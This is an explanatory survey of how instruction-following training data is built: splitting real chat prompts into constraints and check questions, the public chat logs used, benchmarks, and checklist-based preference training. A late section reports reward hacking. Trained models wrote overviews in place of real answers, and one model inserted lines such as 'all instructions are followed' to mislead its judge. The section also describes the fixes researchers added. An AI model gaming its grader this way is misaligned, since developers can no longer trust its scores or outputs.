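# Decomposing real user prompts into constraints and check questions for synthetic training data

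## Constraints, check questions and where constrained prompts come from

People who ask a chatbot about a subject often also set conditions on the answer, such as keeping it under 200 words, sounding formal, using a table or leaving out the politics. Each condition is a *constraint*, an explicit requirement in a prompt that limits what counts as an acceptable response. Ferraz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) estimated in *LLM Self-Correction with DECRIM* that about 30% of real requests to chatbots include constraints. When they gave the large language model GPT-4 a set of such requests, it broke at least one constraint in more than a fifth of them.

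Developers teach models to follow constraints by training them on prompts that contain constraints. The companies with the leading models mostly don't publish these prompts, so academic groups make their own, largely by using other models to generate what is called synthetic data. Some groups start from real user requests. A model splits each request into parts and writes a yes/no question to check each constraint, and the parts are then used to build harder prompts. *ULTRAIF* (An, Sheng et al., 2025) describes a pipeline of this kind. An older and simpler method appends constraints from a fixed list to an existing instruction. It is not obvious which method produces prompts closer to what people ask for, and comparing them requires a few definitions.

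### One prompt taken apart

An and colleagues use the example "In Shakespeare's tone, recommend me ten Chinese books," which has three constraints: the tone, the number of books and the kind of book. Removing all three leaves the *base query*, something like "Recommend me some books." Removing only one gives a *simplified query*. A *check question* asks whether a response meets one constraint.

| Constraint | Simplified query | Check question |
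|---|---|---|
| In Shakespeare's tone | Recommend me ten Chinese books. | Is the response written in Shakespeare's tone? |
| Ten books | In Shakespeare's tone, recommend me some Chinese books. | Does the response recommend exactly ten books? |
| Chinese books | In Shakespeare's tone, recommend me ten books. | Are all the recommended books Chinese? |

The wording in the first row is An and colleagues' own. They name the other two constraints but give no questions for them. A question for the last one is harder to write than it looks because "Chinese" might mean written in Chinese, by Chinese authors, or about China, and anyone answering a yes/no question that repeats the word has to guess which.

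An and colleagues use "evaluation question" for what other work calls a "checklist item" or "rubric item". They took the idea from the benchmark *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024). Evaluators at the time usually gave a response one overall grade or picked the better of two responses, and it was hard to tell why a response had received, say, a 3 out of 5. Qin and colleagues broke 500 instructions into 2,250 yes/no questions, with one expert writing the questions for an instruction and a second checking them. For example, one instruction asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, half of them positive, each with a numbered customer label, and a two-sentence summary at the end. It becomes eight questions, and the one about sentence length gets a "no" if any review runs to two sentences.

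Their score, the Decomposed Requirements Following Ratio, is the share of all questions that get a "yes":

$$\text{DRFR} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} r_{i,j}}{\sum_i m_i}$$

Here $m_i$ is the number of questions for instruction $i$, and $r_{i,j}$ is 1 if the response to that instruction satisfies question $j$ and 0 otherwise. A response that lists ten Chinese books in flat modern English would add two to the numerator and three to the denominator.

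People also agree more when they answer small questions. Qin and colleagues had three experts judge five models' responses to 50 of the instructions, once with overall grades and once with the questions, and compared how often the experts ranked pairs of models the same way. Agreement rose from 0.28 with overall grades to 0.53 with the questions, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The experts still disagreed a lot, even though the questions were meant to be simple.

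### Hard and soft constraints

A *hard constraint* is one that a short program can check, such as a word limit. A *soft constraint*, such as Shakespeare's tone, takes judgement to check. The other two constraints in the example are less clear-cut. A program can count ten books in a numbered list, but it will struggle if the titles are scattered through a paragraph of Shakespearean prose. Checking whether a book is Chinese takes some knowledge of books, so that constraint is soft.

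Checks on hard constraints can also give the wrong result. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a prompt that asks for an email ending in "P.S. I do like the cake". A model that puts the sentence in bold has done what the user wanted, but the asterisks in the markup make a plain string match fail. The paper therefore reports both a strict score and a loose one. For the loose score, the program also tries versions of the response without the markup, or without its first or last line, and accepts the response if any version passes. This can wrongly accept a response that exceeds a word limit, because removing a line may bring it under the limit.

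The usual checker for soft constraints is an *LLM judge*, a language model asked to decide whether a response meets a criterion. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) compared an LLM judge with automatically generated checking programs by giving each an instruction with two responses and having it pick the one that followed the instruction better. When the worse response broke only hard constraints, the programs picked correctly 60.6% of the time and the judge 31.5%. When it broke only soft constraints, the programs picked correctly 13.2% of the time and the judge 48.1%. (Ties presumably count as misses, which would explain scores below 50%.) The judge was especially poor on keywords and lengths, where it has to count. Neither checker looks very accurate, but the results clearly support using programs for hard constraints and a judge for soft ones.

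### Training on constrained prompts

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains a model to imitate the responses in a dataset by raising the probability it assigns to each one given its prompt. The check questions help keep bad responses out of the dataset.

*Preference training* uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one better and one worse. The common method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one, measured against a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. A response that passes its check questions can be paired with one that fails them.

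In *reinforcement learning with checkable rewards*, the model writes its own responses, an automatic checker scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Nobody has to supply a good answer in advance. Peng and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each prompt and rewarded each response with the average of two scores. Programs gave one score for meeting all the hard constraints, and an LLM judge gave the other for meeting all the soft ones.

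### The public logs of real prompts

Methods that start from real prompts get most of them from a few public logs. "Real" here means that people sent the prompts to a chatbot, though the kinds of users differed from site to site.

ShareGPT began as a browser extension that turned ChatGPT conversations into web links to send to friends, and it was not designed as a research dataset. Steven Tey and Dom Eccleston released it within weeks of ChatGPT's debut in late 2022, according to *New ShareGPT Tool Turns ChatGPT Conversations into Sharable Links*. In early 2023 the team behind the open chatbot Vicuna collected about 70,000 of these conversations through the site's public interfaces, according to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023). That team had no plan to release its collection, but other copies circulate, and An and colleagues used one with over 52,000 conversations. People presumably shared the exchanges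 they found impressive or funny, so the log poorly represents the routine requests that make up the majority.

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations collected from April to August 2023 on a free website where anyone could talk to 25 different models without registering, or compare two side by side. Visitors came from about 210,000 IP addresses and gave consent by accepting the terms of use. Nearly half the conversations were with one small model, Vicuna-13B, because the site offered it by default. Zheng and colleagues sorted a sample of the prompts into 20 groups by topic and report that most questions concerned coding and software, which made up five of the groups. Two other groups contained many prompts built on the same template, and scripts may have submitted these in bulk.

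To collect WildChat, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) put two free chatbots on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. One ran on GPT-3.5 and the other on GPT-4. Users got free access in exchange for their data, and had to agree twice, the second time specifically to publication, before they could type anything. The log runs from April 2023 to May 2024 and contains a little over a million conversations. Its prompts average 296 tokens (word fragments), against 94 in ShareGPT and 70 in LMSYS-Chat-1M, but lengths vary so widely that some very long prompts must be raising the average. A classifier put 62% of a sample of English conversations under assistance or creative writing and only 7% under coding. These proportions are very different from those in LMSYS-Chat-1M, although the two groups sorted their prompts by different methods. Zhao and colleagues warn that the site probably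 drew technical people and members of the Reddit forums where the link was shared, and that anonymity may have attracted users with something to hide. A later release, WildChat-4.8M, extends the log to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge, irregular spikes in its daily traffic towards the end.

### Four ways to obtain constrained prompts

Constrained prompts can come from real user prompts, which a model splits into a base query and its constraints. Ferraz and colleagues did this with ShareGPT prompts to build a test set, and the instructions in the hand-checked part have 3.5 constraints on average. UltraIF splits prompts to make new ones. If the model splits a prompt correctly, the constraints are ones that somebody wanted.

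**Appending templated constraints.** A *templated constraint* comes from a fixed list of types with slots to fill, such as "use the word X at least N times". It is added to an existing prompt, called the *seed prompt*. Zhou and colleagues drew up 25 types for their benchmark, all of them hard constraints. Adding one of these to the running example would produce a request for ten Chinese books in an answer without commas. Appended constraints can conflict, for instance when one requires five paragraphs and another requires fewer than 20 words. Zhou and colleagues appended one to three constraints at random, used a model to remove illogical prompts and rephrase the rest, and then reviewed the results by hand. Training data needs many more prompts, so later projects such as AutoIF automated the work.

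**Asking a model to complicate a prompt.** Evol-Instruct, released in 2023 with the WizardLM models, gives a language model an instruction and asks it to write a harder version or a new instruction of a similar kind. "Recommend me ten Chinese books" might become a request for ten novels from the 1930s with a comparison of their narrators. The method needs no list of constraints or log of constrained prompts. An and colleagues object that relying on the model's own idea of a harder prompt narrows the range of prompts, and that nothing checks whether the responses are right. They were arguing for a rival method, but at least the second objection follows from Evol-Instruct's design.

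**Back-translation** starts from a finished response and derives constraints that it already meets, so at least one satisfying answer is known to exist. Peng and colleagues built the training set for VerIF this way. They sampled 25,000 instructions with responses from four existing datasets and had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, write down constraints that each response happened to satisfy, such as its style. Models are unreliable about length, so a script measured the response and wrote the length constraint instead. They then added the constraints to the original instruction. A second model wrote a checking program for every constraint on length, format or keywords, and the rest were tagged for an LLM judge to check during training. After they dropped instructions with fewer than two constraints, about 22,000 remained, with an average of 6.2 constraints each. They chose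 back-translation partly because it produces few unrealistic cases. It avoids impossible combinations, but its constraints describe an existing answer and may not be ones a user would think to ask for.

### The benchmarks

Studies from 2024 and 2025 mostly compare these methods indirectly, by training a model on each kind of data and testing it. Five benchmarks recur across these studies.

IFEval, by Zhou and colleagues, has 541 prompts with templated constraints, and programs do all the scoring. Programs also score Multi-IF, which extends IFEval to 4,501 three-turn conversations in eight languages, as the survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) describes. InFoBench tests a wider range of constraints, including content, style and format, and an LLM judge answers its check questions. *FollowBench* (2023), by Jiang and colleagues, adds up to five constraints to an instruction, one at a time, to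 find the point where a model starts to fail. Its scoring combines rules with an LLM judge. LiveBench covers mathematics, coding and several other skills, and studies of constraints use its instruction-following part. An and colleagues group it with the judge-scored tests in their main text, but their appendix describes automatic scoring against objectively correct answers.

IFEval is the most influential of the five and has the least room for higher scores. In late 2023, GPT-4 met every constraint in 77% of its prompts. Frontier models now score close to perfect on it, according to *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which presents a harder test. IFEval can still separate small models trained on different data, and the 2024 and 2025 studies used it for that purpose. But its constraints are templated and scored by a program, so a high score shows little about whether a model can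 follow a constraint such as writing in Shakespeare's tone.

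## Splitting a real prompt into a base query and constraints

Chat logs mix requests that have constraints with greetings, follow-ups and plain questions, so a pipeline has to select the useful prompts before splitting them. UltraIF uses Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for both steps. An and colleagues gave it each user prompt from their copy of ShareGPT with the same page of instructions, and the model either rejected the prompt or split it into parts.

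### UltraIF's instructions for splitting

The instructions define a constraint as "the smallest unit of restriction or requirement" that a request places on the task. If the request "is not a question", or is simple and has no constraints, Llama should return only `"Complex": False`, and the prompt is not processed further. Read literally, the first condition would reject the Shakespeare example, because it is an order. An and colleagues presumably meant to exclude messages like "thanks" or "go on", and Llama is large enough that it will probably interpret the condition that way most of the time.

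With any other prompt, Llama works out the base query and then looks for constraints in five categories:

| Category | What it covers | Examples in the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Required words, elements or themes | Include the word "beautiful"; a poem about London |
| Numerical | Counts and lengths | One paragraph with three sentences |
| Stylistic | Tone, style and terminology | Formal; encyclopedic |
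| Format | Structure and presentation | A list; JSON; Java |
| Linguistic | Language, dialect, grammar and word forms | In English; lowercase |

The categories overlap a little, since tone comes up under both content and style. This does little harm because the next stage doesn't use the category. The request for a poem about London is harder to split. If London is a constraint, the base query is just "write a poem", and by the same logic "Chinese" is a constraint on the books. But "books" also limits what counts as an acceptable recommendation, so one could strip that request down to "recommend me something". The definition doesn't settle where to stop, so the base query depends partly on the model's judgment of what the user mainly wants.

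Llama must also ignore details that belong to the content of a request, such as the background to a story, unless they directly restrict the response. One ShareGPT prompt in the paper describes a drive to a small village in freezing weather, explains that this is the start of a horror film, and asks for a scene in great detail. The cold and the frozen windshield are background, while "in great detail" is a constraint. The horror film could count as either, since it sets the scene but also determines the tone. An and colleagues seem to have expected mistakes, since Llama gets the rule again when it writes the check questions in a separate step, and can return an empty question for a "constraint" that is really part of the story.

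For each constraint it finds, Llama returns a simplified query that is "polished for coherence and correctness". The polishing matters because deleting a few words often leaves a broken sentence.

### From one prompt to several training pairs

The finished split is a set of triples:

$$X \to \{(x_1, c_1, q_1), \dots, (x_n, c_n, q_n)\}$$

Here $X$ is the original prompt, $c_i$ is one of its $n$ constraints, $x_i$ is the simplified query for that constraint, and $q_i$ is its check question.

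An and colleagues use the triples to train a *composer*, a model that takes a prompt and returns a harder version with a constraint added, plus a check question for that constraint. The composer gets $x_i$ as its input and learns to produce $X$ and $q_i$. The Shakespeare example has three constraints, so it gives three triples and three training pairs:

| Constraint removed ($c_i$) | Input ($x_i$) | Target output ($X$, then $q_i$) |
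|---|---|---|
| In Shakespeare's tone | Recommend me ten Chinese books. | In Shakespeare's tone, recommend me ten Chinese books. *Is the response written in Shakespeare's tone?* |
| Ten books | In Shakespeare's tone, recommend me some Chinese books. | In Shakespeare's tone, recommend me ten Chinese books. *Does the response recommend exactly ten books?* |
| Chinese books | In Shakespeare's tone, recommend me ten books. | In Shakespeare's tone, recommend me ten Chinese books. *Are all the recommended books Chinese?* |

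The target prompt is the same in every row, and only the input and the question change. If Llama removed all three constraints at once, there would be a single pair, and the composer would have to learn to add all three together. Removing them one at a time gives one pair per constraint, and each pair shows how to add one constraint to a prompt that may already have others. The base query, "Recommend me some books", isn't in any of the pairs. It would be an input only if the original prompt had a single constraint.

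This multiplication helps explain how 52,000 conversations, many with more than one user prompt, gave about 200,000 pairs. If prompts averaged 3.5 constraints, as in the test set that Ferraz and colleagues built, 200,000 pairs would come from about 57,000 different prompts. A prompt with ten constraints also supplies ten times as many pairs as a prompt with one, so the composer's training data lean further towards heavily specified requests than the log does.

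### RealInstruct and its hand-checked splits

Ferraz and colleagues needed the same parts for a different purpose. Their RealInstruct is a test set, so a wrong split could count a good response as a failure. They also started from ShareGPT, and filtered it in five steps:

1. They removed the chatbot's replies and kept only the user's first message in each conversation.
2. They removed messages that were not in English.
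3. They removed requests about code, with a small open model, Mistral 7B, as the classifier.
4. They had Mistral pick out the prompts that contained constraints.
5. They read a subset of what remained and kept a prompt only if two reviewers judged it relevant. Reviewers rejected prompts that made no sense without the rest of the conversation, contained personal information or asked for something harmful.

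The fourth step serves the same purpose as UltraIF's `"Complex": False`, but Mistral also got five labelled examples, which show that the distinction can be subtle. A request for a viral app inspired by *The Hunger Games*, with "a fun twist", counts as having constraints, but a request for a way to make money from 100 dollars, as quickly as possible and with good returns, does not. Perhaps the second seemed to need follow-up questions, which was also a reason to answer "no". Mistral probably still found constraints too often, since it found them in 44% of the English non-code requests, while the human reviewers found them in 30% of the subset they read.

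GPT-4 then split each prompt into a task, its context and its constraints. Context means text that the user has pasted in or a description of the situation. Ferraz and colleagues found this more reliable than asking for only a task and constraints, though they give no figures. One of the worked examples they gave GPT-4 suggests why. A sales manager pastes in an email that a client hasn't answered and asks for a follow-up that is as brief as possible. Without a context category, GPT-4 would have to put the old email under the task or the constraints, and its contents could easily be mistaken for requirements. Ferraz and colleagues then rejoined the task and context, which gives roughly a base query. UltraIF has no separate category for context and relies on the rule about content details.

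They then checked 302 of the splits by hand and had to correct or rewrite 42.4% of them, ending up with 1,055 constraints. That is a lot, especially since reviewers were told to change a split only if leaving it alone would interfere with judging responses. They looked for missing and invented constraints, unrelated requirements lumped together, and constraints that made no sense without the others. Another 842 prompts, with 2,500 constraints, went unchecked into a set for developing methods. The splits came from the March 2023 version of GPT-4, and current models would probably do better. But UltraIF's splitter is from 2024, and An and colleagues report no such check, so the share of bad splits behind their 200,000 pairs is unknown.

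Some disagreements between splits are harmless. One prompt asks for a blog post that answers eleven questions about toasters and their makers. A worked example for GPT-4 splits this prompt into eight constraints, while the finished RealInstruct lists ten. Both lists cover what the user asked for, although UltraIF would get eight training pairs from one and ten from the other.

Background details are a more serious problem. In another RealInstruct prompt, the user asks for a plan for a television series about a student band on tour and mentions that the parents don't know about the tour. RealInstruct lists this as a constraint, but under UltraIF's rule it would probably count as part of the story. A plot in which the parents come along wouldn't be what the user asked for, so RealInstruct's reading seems better here.

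A newer pipeline does more of its filtering after the split. For *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, the open model Qwen3-Next-80B listed every constraint in the English conversations of LMSYS-Chat-1M. Automatic filters then removed duplicates, unsafe constraints and any that weren't in English. Further filters removed constraints that suited only one context and ones that models follow by default, such as "Answer in proper English." The result is a pool of standalone rules like "All responses must be snarky." Unlike UltraIF's triples, this pool doesn't keep each constraint with its original request.

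### What splitting errors cost

An and colleagues didn't compare composers trained on good and bad splits. The closest evidence comes from DeCRIM, a method by Ferraz and colleagues in which a model corrects its own responses. The model answers a request and then lists the request's constraints. A second model, the critic, checks the answer against each constraint and reports any failures, and the first model rewrites the answer. The checking and rewriting can take up to ten rounds.

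In the main experiments, a later version of Mistral 7B wrote the answers, and the critic was a copy of it trained to imitate GPT-4-Turbo's judgements. Ferraz and colleagues compared a list of constraints that Mistral wrote itself with the reference list that comes with each test set, which they treat as a perfect split. The baseline was Mistral with a reminder to follow all the constraints. The scores are the percentage of prompts for which the response met every constraint.

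| Setup | RealInstruct | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder only | 76.8 | 60.1 |
| DeCRIM with Mistral's own splits | 80.5 | 60.8 |
| DeCRIM with perfect splits | 82.4 | 64.9 |

Relative to the baseline, the gain on RealInstruct was 4.8% with Mistral's own splits and 7.3% with perfect splits. On IFEval, the gains were 1.2% and 8.0%. Mistral's own splits therefore gave about two-thirds of the gain from perfect splits on RealInstruct, but only about a seventh on IFEval. On RealInstruct, the difference between the two kinds of split is about six prompts out of 302, which could easily be chance. On IFEval, it is about 22 out of 541, which is less likely to be chance.

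The critic mattered more than the split. With perfect splits and the best critics available, Mistral reached 93.7 on RealInstruct and 80.4 on IFEval. The RealInstruct score is probably too high, because GPT-4-Turbo was both the critic and the final scorer. Mistral with no extra training was a poor critic of its own work. On RealInstruct it scored 75.2 with its own splits, slightly below the baseline, and 78.5 with perfect ones. The method didn't help Vicuna, whose RealInstruct score fell from 57.6 to 57.0 even with perfect splits and the trained critic.

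All of this measures correction at the time of answering, so it bears on training data only by analogy. If DeCRIM's list leaves out a constraint, the critic never checks it. If the list contains an invented one, the critic may have the model "fix" an answer that was already good. In UltraIF the list is only used to make training pairs, and the same mistakes should have different effects:

- A missed constraint costs one pair. The others are still usable, because the original prompt contains the constraint whether or not Llama noticed it.
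- An invented constraint is worse. There is nothing to remove, so the input and the target prompt are nearly the same, and the composer learns to add nothing and attach a question about a requirement that isn't there.
- Two requirements lumped together teach the composer to add both at once with a single question, and a judge then has to give one answer for the two of them.

A composer trained on 200,000 pairs can probably tolerate some random mistakes of this kind, but it is more likely to learn a consistent mistake, such as treating every plot detail as background.

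### What a flat list leaves out

Even when UltraIF splits a prompt correctly, the result is a flat list of constraints, each with the same standing and its own question. Real requests sometimes have more structure.

Order and branching are the clearest examples of what a flat list of constraints loses. *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (Wen, Ke et al., 2024) introduces ComplexBench, a test set of 1,150 instructions, more than half of which involve a sequence or a branch. One asks for an introduction to the *Mona Lisa* that gives the year of creation, then the background and finally the painting's impact. A list of three required topics would lose the order. Another asks for a description of a painting, in English if the painting contains an animal and in Chinese if it doesn't. A flat list would contain both "in English" and "in Chinese", so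 a correct response would fail one of them.

ComplexBench deals with this by recording which check questions depend on others. If a response takes the wrong branch, every question about the right branch counts as a "no", and a failure at one step of a sequence carries over to the later steps. Wen and colleagues tested the scoring on 500 pairs of responses that people had also compared. The automatic scores matched people's preferences on 61.4% of the pairs with the dependencies and 57.4% without them, a small improvement of about 20 pairs.

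The structure also makes instructions harder to follow. GPT-4 met 88% of the requirements when the constraints all applied together, but about 77% when the instruction involved a sequence or a branch. Training data without sequences and branches would therefore leave out a harder kind of instruction. For *LsrIF* (2026), GPT-4.1 wrote training prompts from a tree of constraints instead of a list. Some parts of the tree apply together, some in order and some only under a condition, and the evaluation covers only the branch whose condition holds. GPT-4.1 chose the constraints itself, so *LsrIF* does not split real prompts, but a splitter could in principle return the same kind of tree.

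The effect of the missing structure depends on who wrote the prompts. Wen and colleagues sampled 300 everyday prompts and 300 professional ones from a chat service with over a million daily users. The everyday prompts had fairly simple structures that earlier benchmarks already covered, while the professional ones included branches and nested combinations. A pipeline that draws on ShareGPT probably loses little by leaving this structure out, and one that draws on business users' prompts would lose more.

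A constraint may also cover only part of the response. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes wanting "a paragraph in French somewhere" from wanting section 2.1 in French. Its example task asks for a document about the Ice Hockey World Championships with three sections, each with its own constraints. The history section must be in German. If a splitter shortens this to "in German", the check question becomes "Is the response written in German?", and the answer for a correct document may well be "no".

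The benchmarks that Goldstein and colleagues compare with theirs, including IFEval and ComplexBench, check every constraint against the whole response. On their tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 when constraints applied to single sections and 0.71 when they applied to the whole response. The two groups of tasks differ in other ways, so the gap isn't purely an effect of scope, but it suggests that removing a constraint's scope changes the task.

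Constraints on parts of a response also occur in ordinary chat. In RealInstruct, 68 of the 1,055 constraints apply to each item separately, such as a request for three recommended dishes at every restaurant. A flat list can handle these if the wording of each constraint includes its scope. Splitting constraints into the "smallest unit", as UltraIF requires, may drop the scope and leave only "three dishes".

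Conditions can disappear in the same way. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) studies the instructions that developers write for AI agents, which are systems that use a language model and tools to carry out tasks. With a user's request added, these instructions average 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints. Some constraints apply only in certain cases, such as a rule to include the keyword "paper" if the output is longer than 100 words. Without the condition, a short answer that rightly omits the word would fail.

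Other requirements are never stated at all. A developer might include a sample answer in Shakespearean English and expect the model to copy the style. UltraIF's instructions to Llama don't mention requirements that a user conveys only through an example, so Llama could easily miss that one. (It also falls outside the definition of a constraint as an explicit requirement, though it limits the acceptable responses just as much.)

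Qi and colleagues had GPT-4o go through each set of instructions block by block and label every constraint as plain, conditional or implied by an example. Where a condition was only implied, GPT-4o wrote it out as an if-then rule. It then split each conditional constraint into a yes/no question about whether the condition holds and a plain constraint to check when it does. People reviewed the results. A pipeline like UltraIF could adopt this fairly easily, though some constraints would then need a second question.

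Qi and colleagues estimate that about 43% of the constraints were conditional, and models handled these badly. GPT-4o met 58% of the plain constraints but 35% of the conditional ones. When they removed the condition from the constraints that four models had failed, so that the rule always applied, the models succeeded on more than 30% of them. In those cases, the models had had trouble deciding whether the rule applied.

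About a quarter of the instructions also contained rules about other rules, such as which of two constraints takes priority. A list that treats all constraints equally can't express that. But developers write these long instructions for software that must handle many situations. Someone typing a single request into a chatbot has much less need for conditions and priorities.

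## Writing check questions and trusting the answers

After Llama has split a prompt, it writes the check questions one at a time. An and colleagues give it the original prompt and a single constraint, and ask for a question that "human evaluators" could use to decide whether a response meets that constraint, though in practice a language model answers it. Llama must ignore the prompt's other constraints, so that a "no" shows which constraint the response failed. A single question covering the whole Shakespeare example would get the same "no" whether the problem was nine books, a French novel or modern English. Llama can still return an empty question if the "constraint" is really content, but it may well repeat the mistake it made when splitting the prompt. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) describes a similar prompt that produces several yes/no checks per constraint.

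The composer learns from these questions to write its own. An and colleagues publish six examples of its work, including these two:

| Original prompt | Constraint added | Check question |
|---|---|---|
| What is the meaning of life? | Explain it in 5 paragraphs. | Is the response to the question explained in exactly 5 paragraphs? |
| Describe the opening scene of a horror film on a frozen road. (shortened) | Write it in the style of a gothic horror author. | Does the response evoke a dark, eerie, and ominous atmosphere, characteristic of gothic horror? |

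The question about paragraphs repeats the constraint almost word for word. A short program could count the paragraphs, but UltraIF leaves every question to an LLM judge, including the counting questions that the judge handled badly in Peng and colleagues' test. The gothic question is narrower than its constraint. An author's style includes vocabulary and sentence structure, but the question is only about atmosphere, so a frightening scene in plain modern English would probably pass. In another example, the composer adds a wish to focus on nature, food and local culture to a question about visiting Okinawa. One check question covers all three topics, so the judge has to decide whether a response that includes only two should pass.

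### RLCF and its two kinds of checklist

Check questions, which UltraIF needs for the harder prompts it builds, are also useful for ordinary prompts. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan et al., 2025) takes 130,000 prompts from WildChat, leaves them unchanged, and generates a list of questions for each. The prompts stay as realistic as the log they came from, but they don't get any harder. The dataset is called WildChecklists and the training method Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback (RLCF), although the training step is DPO.

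These questions cover more than constraints. Viswanathan and colleagues want a response to count as acceptable if and only if every answer is "yes", so a checklist has to include everything that makes a response good. For example, one user asked how dyspraxia, a coordination disorder, affects incident command in the fire service. The prompt has no explicit constraints, and UltraIF would probably discard it. The checklist for this prompt has five questions, including whether the text flows logically and whether it is concise.

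The simpler way to get a checklist is *direct extraction*. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, lists the prompt's requirements as questions. Viswanathan and colleagues worried that such a list might only rephrase the prompt.

Their alternative, which they call "candidate-based", uses four smaller Qwen models, with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, to generate responses of varying quality. The 72B model reads these and writes a checklist of all the ways in which they could fail. For the request for ten Chinese books, direct extraction would probably give the same three questions as UltraIF. But a very small model might invent a title or list the same novel twice, and the candidate-based checklist could then include questions about whether all ten books exist and are different.

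Viswanathan and colleagues compared the two methods on prompts from InFoBench. They rated the checklists for 50 prompts by hand, and GPT-4o rated those for all 500 without being shown which method had produced them. The ratings covered whether the questions follow from the prompt (natural), don't depend on opinion (objective) and each cover a single point (atomic), and whether the checklist includes everything important (comprehensive).

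| | By hand: direct | By hand: failure-based | GPT-4o: direct | GPT-4o: failure-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 85.1 |
| Objective | 88.5 | 91.9 | 88.9 | 89.7 |
| Comprehensive | 74.0 | 82.0 | 69.2 | 64.8 |
| Atomic | 68.0 | 90.0 | 98.6 | 99.0 |
| Chosen as the better checklist (%) | 38.0 | 56.0 | 40.6 | 51.2 |

The failure-based checklists were rated better overall both times. The hand ratings favored them on 28 prompts to 19, which could easily be chance, but GPT-4o's 256 to 203 is less likely to be. Viswanathan and colleagues describe the two sets of ratings as agreeing in direction, but they differ on comprehensiveness, where GPT-4o favored direct extraction. They also differ on whether the questions are atomic. This was the largest difference between the methods in the hand ratings, while GPT-4o gave both methods nearly full marks. Perhaps GPT-4o doesn't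 mark down questions that combine several things, like the one about Okinawa.

### Turning answers into preference pairs

When the 72B model writes a failure-based checklist, it also gives each question an importance weight from 0 to 100. In the fire service example, explaining the effects of dyspraxia gets 100, logical flow gets 90 and being concise gets 75.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model that Viswanathan and colleagues wanted to improve, then writes two responses to every prompt. The 72B model scores each response on each question from 0 to 100, even though these are yes/no questions. A score of 50 means roughly "adequate but with notable flaws". Viswanathan and colleagues generate 25 scores for every question, with enough randomness that the scores vary, and take the average.

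For some questions, a program checks the response in addition to the LLM judge. Viswanathan and colleagues tell a model to write a program only if it is certain that the code will check the requirement exactly, and otherwise to leave the question to a human colleague, "a reliable and cheap expert". The colleague is fictional and the LLM judge answers those questions alone, but the story presumably discourages the model from writing bad code. In their worked examples, a program checks whether a text contains any Arabic, but not whether a course outline includes two mid-term exams and a final, because there are many ways to write that.

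A program's verdict counts as 0 or 100, and Viswanathan and colleagues average it with the judge's score. The total for a response is then a weighted average over the checklist:

$$S = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $s_k$ is the score on question $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. One user asked for a sentence with the word "dense". The checklist asks whether the text contains the word (weight 100) and whether it is a coherent, grammatical sentence (weight 75). A response that puts the word into a garbled sentence might score 100 and 20, for a total of $(100 \times 100 + 75 \times 20)/175$, or about 66. That is high for a useless sentence, but for DPO it matters whether the other response scored higher.

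Programs sometimes misjudge hard constraints, which is a reason to give the judge half the weight on them even though Peng and colleagues found programs more reliable there. When a user asked for a Spanish translation of a greeting, one response was a jumble of Spanish and fragments of other languages. The program gave it 100, while the judge, using a checklist, gave it 0. Without the checklist, the same judge also gave it 100.

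Viswanathan and colleagues kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one question, which should be about 52,000, and treated the response with the higher total as the better one. A pair with similar totals could therefore stay in if one response was much better on a single point. Selecting by the difference in totals instead gave almost the same results when they dropped 20% or 40% of the pairs. Dropping 90% made the results much worse with either rule.

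The judge uses nearly all the computing time. Grading took 92 hours on eight high-end graphics processors, and training took about three. With five scores per question instead of 25, grading took 40 hours, and the trained model did about as well on IFEval and InFoBench but improved less consistently on FollowBench.

### Overviews instead of answers

In early experiments, the trained models sometimes wrote a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself. An overview can touch on every point in a checklist, so a judge that checks the questions one by one may well pass it. Viswanathan and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted.

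They responded by adding the same question to every checklist, with the maximum weight of 100. This *universal requirement* asks whether the response addresses the request directly, "without excessive or off-topic information", and whether its tone suits the context. (It is really two questions in one, so it breaks their own rule about atomic questions.)

*AdvancedIF* (2025) also trains models on check questions. In its first experiments, the model misled the judge more crudely, by adding lines such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses. A similar remedy, giving every prompt two extra criteria about attempts to mislead the judge, stopped the problem.

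UltraIF has no general question of this kind. A response can pass every check on the added constraints and still answer the base query poorly, unless the judge fails it for a problem those checks don't cover.

### What the checklists did for the trained model

The table compares Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before and after training. The bottom row shows DPO with the same 72B judge, also with 25 scores per response, but with a single overall rating instead of a checklist. The IFEval and FollowBench columns give the percentage of prompts for which the response met every constraint.

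| Training | IFEval, loose | IFEval, strict | InFoBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 |
| RLCF, direct checklists | 74.3 | 69.5 | 84.3 | 72.8 |
| RLCF, failure-based checklists | 77.3 | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 |
| Same judge, no checklist | 73.0 | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 |

On InFoBench, both kinds of checklist raised the score by about six points. On the other two benchmarks, only the failure-based checklists clearly helped. Directly extracted checklists lowered the strict IFEval score by three points and raised the FollowBench score by little more than one. (The paper reports an IFEval average of 76.9 for direct extraction, but its four component scores average 75.8, below the untrained model's 77.3.) On IFEval, the failure-based checklists improved only the loose score, by about 12 prompts out of 541, and left the strict score unchanged. Viswanathan and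 colleagues say that small differences on IFEval are probably noise.

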